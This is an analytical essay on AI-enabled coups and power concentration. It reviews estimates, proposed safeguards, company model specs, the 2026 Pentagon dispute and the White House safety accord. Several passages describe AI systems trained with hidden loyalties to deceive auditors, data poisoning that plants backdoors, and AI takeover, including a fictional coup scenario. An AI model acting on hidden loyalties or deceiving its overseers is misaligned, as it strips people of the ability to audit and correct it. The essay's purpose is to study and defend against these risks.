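The best reply to Steckler is that a plotter doesn't have to defeat the whole US military. A coup needs enough force in the capital and inaction almost everywhere else, so the equipment on 750 foreign bases matters only if its crews decide to intervene.

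Armies might also change faster than in the past. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that every country's military will eventually have to depend on AI to defend against other countries' AI. If automated AI research turned one company's short lead into a very large one, only that company's own AI might be able to defend against its systems. The police and the military would then rely entirely on that company. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and develop weapons that threaten the US military. There is already some evidence that war speeds up change. Manson expects Ukraine and Russia to make about four million drones each in 2026, though these are much simpler than the autonomous drones the United States is trying to develop.

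Steckler's point about compounding obstacles also needs qualifying, because the steps in a coup are not independent. A sudden advance in AI would make several of them easier at once. Five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, would all succeed about 3% of the time, but the chance is higher if the steps tend to succeed together. A plotter can also choose between routes, which further raises the chance of success.

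Much therefore depends on whether armies and factories can change nearly as fast as AI does. Evidence from 2026 supports Steckler's argument, because autonomous weapons are still unreliable and people operate nearly everything. His argument hardly applies to the conventional route, in which a leader uses prosecutors, emergency powers and election victories instead of weapons.

### Estimates from November 2026

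*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous essay that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, tries to estimate how likely the possible routes are. It gives a probability of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and researchers solve the alignment problem. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both happen would get 11.5%, plus whatever risk they see in other circumstances.

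The figures have wide ranges and combine gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are also gut estimates, though more detailed ones. The model can make the author's judgements consistent, but it adds no independent evidence.

Most of this risk involves heads of government. The author thinks the two most likely routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and the leader of a democracy joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, or roughly a third of the total. That figure is low mainly because a company's own government could notice its growing power and stop it, which is also a weakness of the build-up route.

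The 2025 paper puts more emphasis on the leaders of AI projects, and its fullest scenario ends with one of them overthrowing the president. The November essay gives a good reason to worry more about presidents. A commenter on Cotra's essay similarly argued that the government is more likely to nationalise AI companies, partly or fully, and give the executive branch great influence over what their models are trained to do. An alliance between a president and a company would have both the company's AI and the president's power to keep the state from interfering.

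The 23% estimate is for control of humanity's future, which is different from the probability of a coup. An autocrat whose country overtook the democracies might not need a coup, because he or she would already be in power. A coup that gave someone control of a single country would count only if it led to control of humanity's future.

### Coups and AI takeover

Davidson thinks AI-enabled coups are comparable in importance to AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for themselves, but much more neglected. He has argued that one person ruling the whole world might be even worse than AI ruling it. He thinks that even if it were only a tenth as bad, coups are so neglected that much more work on preventing them would be justified.

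Some readers objected to the last step, arguing that preventing coups could do more harm than good. Suppose AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and human takeover would destroy a tenth of it. If a human coup ended the race to build AI and removed the danger of AI takeover, the coup would be the smaller expected loss whenever the chance of AI takeover was otherwise above 10%.

The objection assumes that a coup would make AI takeover much less likely, but there are several reasons to doubt this. A coup in one country wouldn't necessarily end the race with others. The plotter would also have to trust AI to seize power for them, and could not easily have people check it, because most people would oppose the plan. A plotter might train AI systems to hide their loyalties and deceive auditors, put them into the military without proper safeguards, and carry out plans that nobody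 else had examined. These steps would give an AI with goals of its own a very good opportunity to take over. If the systems did hand power to the plotter, that would suggest that they were well aligned, in which case AI takeover was probably unlikely anyway and the coup would mostly have replaced a future in which nobody seized power.

Even this evidence would be ambiguous, because an AI with its own goals might let a human leader appear to rule for as long as the leader was useful. *New 80k problem profile*, a post about the 80,000 Hours analysis of power concentration, mentions a complaint that most takeovers would involve both people and AI systems seeking power, so human and AI takeovers would be hard to tell apart at the time. Another complaint is that the distinction matters little, because most of the value of the future would be lost either way.

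The two risks often call for the same measures. Searching models for hidden goals, for example, could reveal a loyalty to an executive or an aim that arose by accident. But a measure that reduces one risk can increase the other. Cotra notes that keeping several AI companies at the same level would prevent any one from becoming dominant, but that the closer race would leave each less time to make its systems safe. Merging them into a single project could ease the race, but would put the most powerful AI under the control of fewer people.

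## Proposed safeguards and what has been done

Davidson and colleagues propose rules about what AI systems may do, technical measures to enforce those rules, and arrangements that give more people the knowledge and tools to stop a plotter. They want these safeguards in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup. Automated AI research could bring the dangerous capabilities quickly, so the work would have to start well before then.

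### Rules

The rules could go into laws, contracts, company policies or model specs. A model spec is a document that describes how an AI system should behave, and developers use it to train the system. Laws are hard to pass or repeal, while companies can easily adopt or drop a policy. Davidson and colleagues focus on model specs and on contracts between AI companies and governments.

The basic rule proposed for model specs is that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help anyone break it. But some steps towards a coup may be legal. Giving a model a secret loyalty might break no law, so the spec has to forbid it separately, along with any help in getting around a company's security. These rules are hard to apply because researchers who develop alignment audits or measure dangerous capabilities may have legitimate reasons to train models with hidden loyalties or without guardrails, and an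 AI system can't easily tell them from people plotting a coup. The system could do the work but log it, so that reviewers can later check it against the person's official duties. Or it could wait for several people to approve the work, with projects that use more computing power needing more approvals.

No one in the armed forces should command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Each junior officer could control a small group of machines, so that a general could move a large force only through human subordinates. The paper's appendix has more speculative ideas, such as forbidding fully autonomous weapons to fire on the country's own citizens, leaving human soldiers to deal with any domestic insurrection, and hard-coding a remote off-switch that works regardless of what the machine's neural network has learned. To address the risk that a company builds up a civilian robot industry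 and then converts it to weapons, the appendix suggests that governments oversee factories based on what they could quickly switch to making, regardless of what they make now.

Somebody also has to decide what the spec means in cases nobody foresaw. If AI systems follow the intentions of the people who wrote it, those people gain enormous power, since nobody else may know what they intended. If the systems defer to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. Courts don't pose that danger today, because an army would be unlikely to support judges who claimed the right to govern. If the systems interpret the text for themselves, a plotter may find a loophole. Davidson and colleagues don't settle on an answer, but they recommend a very large effort to find strange cases in advance and test both the spec and the models against them.

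### Enforcement

Companies already train models to refuse harmful requests and monitor how people use them. The same safeguards could cover requests for help with a coup, but such requests may look innocent in a single conversation, because lobbying is legal and people have to find software flaws before they can fix them. Davidson and colleagues therefore want companies to keep logs and look for patterns across many sessions, taking the user's job into account.

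Someone could train a model to pass every such test and misbehave only when it mattered. Alignment audits, which investigate whether a model has hidden objectives, are meant to catch this. The auditors should see the model's internal workings and its training data, and ideally the training code and the full history of changes to it. Independent auditors would be best. If a company refuses them full access, its own staff could carry out the deeper audit while outsiders do a more limited one, though staff are badly placed to investigate a chief executive they depend on.

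In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, questioning the small test models mostly missed the loyalty, but inspecting the training data found the poisoned examples. This is a good argument for deep access, at least for narrow loyalties.

Kwon, Lamerton and co-authors call the threat of secret loyalties serious but addressable. *AI Integrity* shows how much remains to be done. It describes four lines of defence:

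- Infrastructure security keeps attackers away from the systems that companies use to develop and run models.
- Data auditing filters out poisoned material and records where the training data came from.
- Model auditing tests a model's behaviour and searches its weights, the numbers that it learned in training, for malicious patterns.
- AI control starts from the assumption that nobody can be certain a model is clean, and monitors it in use so as to block harmful actions.

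The report describes all four as significantly underdeveloped and says companies are unlikely to pay for the necessary research without government help. It also gives a reason not to rely on spot checks of training data, which is that a sample from a huge dataset would probably miss a small number of malicious documents. Researchers at Anthropic found that 250 such documents could plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger activates) in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters.

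Security measures should make it harder to plant a secret loyalty in a model. Most security is meant to keep outsiders out, but these measures must also withstand the company's most senior people. Davidson and colleagues suggest that separate human teams control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work, and that several people review all the code. Companies could require several people's permission to use a guardrail-free model, which follows instructions without the usual refusals. They could also take a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store copies in several places, so that anyone could check whether the model had changed. A fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty that was already there when training ended.

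Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, is a difficult problem for all of these safeguards, because technical staff do it constantly in ordinary research and any fine-tuning could produce a model that acts against the original spec.

The last technical measure is to test everything together. A designated team would try to obtain a guardrail-free model and to plant a secret loyalty, under conditions as realistic as possible. *AI Integrity* similarly recommends that teams from the US intelligence agencies test the companies' security. These teams have the skills, but a head of state planning a coup would then have subordinates who knew each company's weaknesses. It would be safer to have several testers who answer to different authorities.

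### Sharing power and its costs

All these rules and tests work only if someone outside the plot can see what is happening. Davidson and colleagues want companies to disclose what their models can do, including models used only internally, and who is using them, for what purpose and with how much computing power. If publishing this information would be dangerous, companies should still share it with many employees, officials, expert bodies and legislators from all the major parties. Whistleblowers would need legal protection. AI systems could also alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup.

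Other people should also have a say in decisions. A company could have a strong, independent board, and its contract with a government could let either side veto especially dangerous projects. Davidson and colleagues think such contracts are particularly promising because they are fairly easy to introduce.

Access is more complicated, because the safest arrangement depends on what the AI can do.

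| Capability | Who should have access, according to Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Weapons research | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing development and use |
| Cyber offence and defence | First the people who secure critical systems, under monitoring; others later |
| AI research | Employees in several teams, and auditors |
| Strategy and general office work | The public where possible; otherwise many people, including legislators from all parties |

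Sharing a dangerous AI capability, such as weapons design, makes a coup harder but gives terrorists and hostile states more chances to obtain it. As a compromise, Davidson and colleagues propose giving such capabilities to several trusted bodies and having more than one of them monitor use. They strongly oppose leaving them with one person or group. Denying everyone access works only if the guardrails are unbreakable, because otherwise one person who got past them would have the exclusive access that the rule was meant to prevent.

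Several AI projects can check one another but have less time for safety. A single project could spend more on safety and protect its models better from theft, but it would be very hard to audit, since even the AI systems doing an internal audit might be secretly loyal. It would also have less reason to share its best models, because it would have no competitors for customers. Davidson and colleagues therefore oppose merging projects unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If projects do merge, they prefer a partnership between government and companies to nationalisation. They want several organisations to sell access to the models, and legislators, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee the project.

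Cotra thinks that keeping rival AI companies level with the leading one would be risky and hard to engineer, so she looks for other ways to limit the leader's power. In June 2026 she proposed that the law require AI companies to sell any model they use internally. She also proposed that it require them to train models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them differently. Both proposals need a third party to check that the companies comply.

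The first proposal would do a lot to prevent exclusive access, but it conflicts with the reasons for keeping dangerous capabilities from the public. A strict version of Cotra's rule would have required Anthropic to sell Claude Mythos Preview to anyone or stop using it, rather than restrict it to selected companies. Requiring companies to share internal models with auditors and other trusted bodies would avoid this problem but give the public less protection. The second proposal is close to Davidson and colleagues' own rules, and a hidden loyalty would be just as hard to detect under it.

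### What would have stopped Reeves?

In a fictional scenario, Reeves, the head of a merged US government project, makes its AI secretly loyal to himself and overthrows the president. The safeguards could have stopped him at several points.

| Step | Safeguard | Could Reeves remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The government merges the AI projects and gives Reeves broad powers | Several projects, or one with outside oversight and divided authority | No, the government decides this before he has much power |
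| He replaces researchers with AI that answers only to him | A spec that puts the law first; human teams that control separate stages of the work | Probably, if these are only internal policies |
| He keeps the best AI adviser for himself | Equal access for the board, employees, auditors and legislators | Perhaps, by citing national security, but they would know they had lost access |
| His AI makes its successors secretly loyal | AI that refuses; logs and code review; security that binds the head of the project | Yes, if he can obtain a guardrail-free model and control the logs |
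| The new systems pass outside tests | Auditors with full access and comparable AI | He could refuse access, but the army could refuse to buy |
| The army deploys the systems | Suppliers that use AI from different projects | No, but the merger has already removed the other projects |
| Robots surround the White House | Off-switches that Reeves's AI did not design | Not by then, if other people built and control them |

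The safeguards that would stop the loyalty from being planted are inside Reeves's own project, where he has the most control. Dividing command among officers would do little by the end, because the robots secretly obey someone outside the chain of command. The merger matters more than any later step because it removes both the independent suppliers and the outsiders who could have understood his systems.

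Davidson and colleagues accept that a leader powerful enough to stage such a coup could first remove many of the safeguards, but they give several reasons to think the safeguards would still help. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own. Removing safeguards that give other powerful people information or a share in decisions would harm those people, who could resist together. And if a safeguard takes researchers little time, a leader has no good excuse for dropping it.

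They also expect many plotters to be opportunists who would seize power if it were easy but would not spend years dismantling obstacles. Reeves is an opportunist at first, so a system that refused, or a second person who had to approve the order, might have stopped him. A determined president with a loyal party and a compliant court would be much harder to stop.

Finally, they argue that even powerful leaders have an interest in preventing coups, because nobody knows who will be in a position to carry one out. I find this the weakest part of the reply, because the heads of the leading AI companies and governments already know they are more likely than anyone else to be in that position. They may still fear one another, which is a better reason for them to accept limits soon, while none of them is far ahead.

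### Company rules in 2026

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. Like the 2025 paper, it raises the concern that AI could replace the people whose cooperation a plotter needs. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to refuse to help plotters, even when the request comes from Anthropic, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. One of the constitution's few absolute rules prohibits Claude from assisting an attempt to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. In less extreme cases, Claude should consider whether the people involved are using a fair process, whether courts, elections or other checks still constrain them, and whether they are acting openly.

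This is close to what Davidson and colleagues recommended for model specs, but it constrains Claude more than Anthropic. Anthropic writes the constitution and can revise it. The constitution applies to the company's general-access models, but some specialised models don't fully follow it. It also asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, including legitimate retraining. Claude can refuse an executive's order, but an executive who controlled the training process could train a successor that wouldn't, and only internal security and outside audits would prevent that.

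OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Faithfulness to human intent is now the foundation, and human agency is another of the five values. Models should serve what people value within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. When the person giving instructions wants power, a spec founded on faithfulness depends heavily on those boundaries, which OpenAI can change. Publishing the spec, one of the forms of transparency that Davidson and colleagues ask for, lets outsiders notice such a change but doesn't reveal whether an internal model follows a different spec.

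### The Pentagon dispute

A contract can bind both a company and a government, which a company's own spec can't do. In early 2026 the US Defense Department demanded terms that would let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

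Neither exception mentions coups, but autonomous weapons are essential to most of the military routes to a coup, and mass surveillance would help a leader dismantling democracy from within. Davidson and colleagues were right that a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms on its own. The department had to ask Anthropic, which could refuse. But the government could punish the company and buy from someone else. Having several suppliers protects an army against one supplier's secret loyalties, but it makes a supplier that insists on limits easier to replace. The limits would be much stronger if every leading company demanded them, or if Congress wrote them into law.

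### The White House commitment

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a two-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four parts. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, and hire an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

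Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). Duball describes the accord as a stopgap while Congress is deadlocked and the president opposes legislation. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) adds that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

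In December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have its board committee meet by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

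The external auditor and the board committee resemble two of Davidson and colleagues' recommendations. A committee that heard directly from auditors could learn things that a chief executive wanted to hide, but its independence would be doubtful where the chief executive controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors. The auditor's task is also narrower than an alignment audit. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls work as intended, and the risks named in the accord are cyber, biological and chemical threats and models that hack other systems. The controls could work as the chief executive intended and still miss a model's loyalty to the chief executive.

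The four parts don't require companies to share their best models with anyone or to report to legislators from both parties, and they don't limit what the government does with AI. The task force that agreed on the dates with the companies belongs to the administration, and the director of national intelligence chairs it. Davidson and colleagues wanted the legislature to share in that oversight, since the head of state might be the one plotting a coup.
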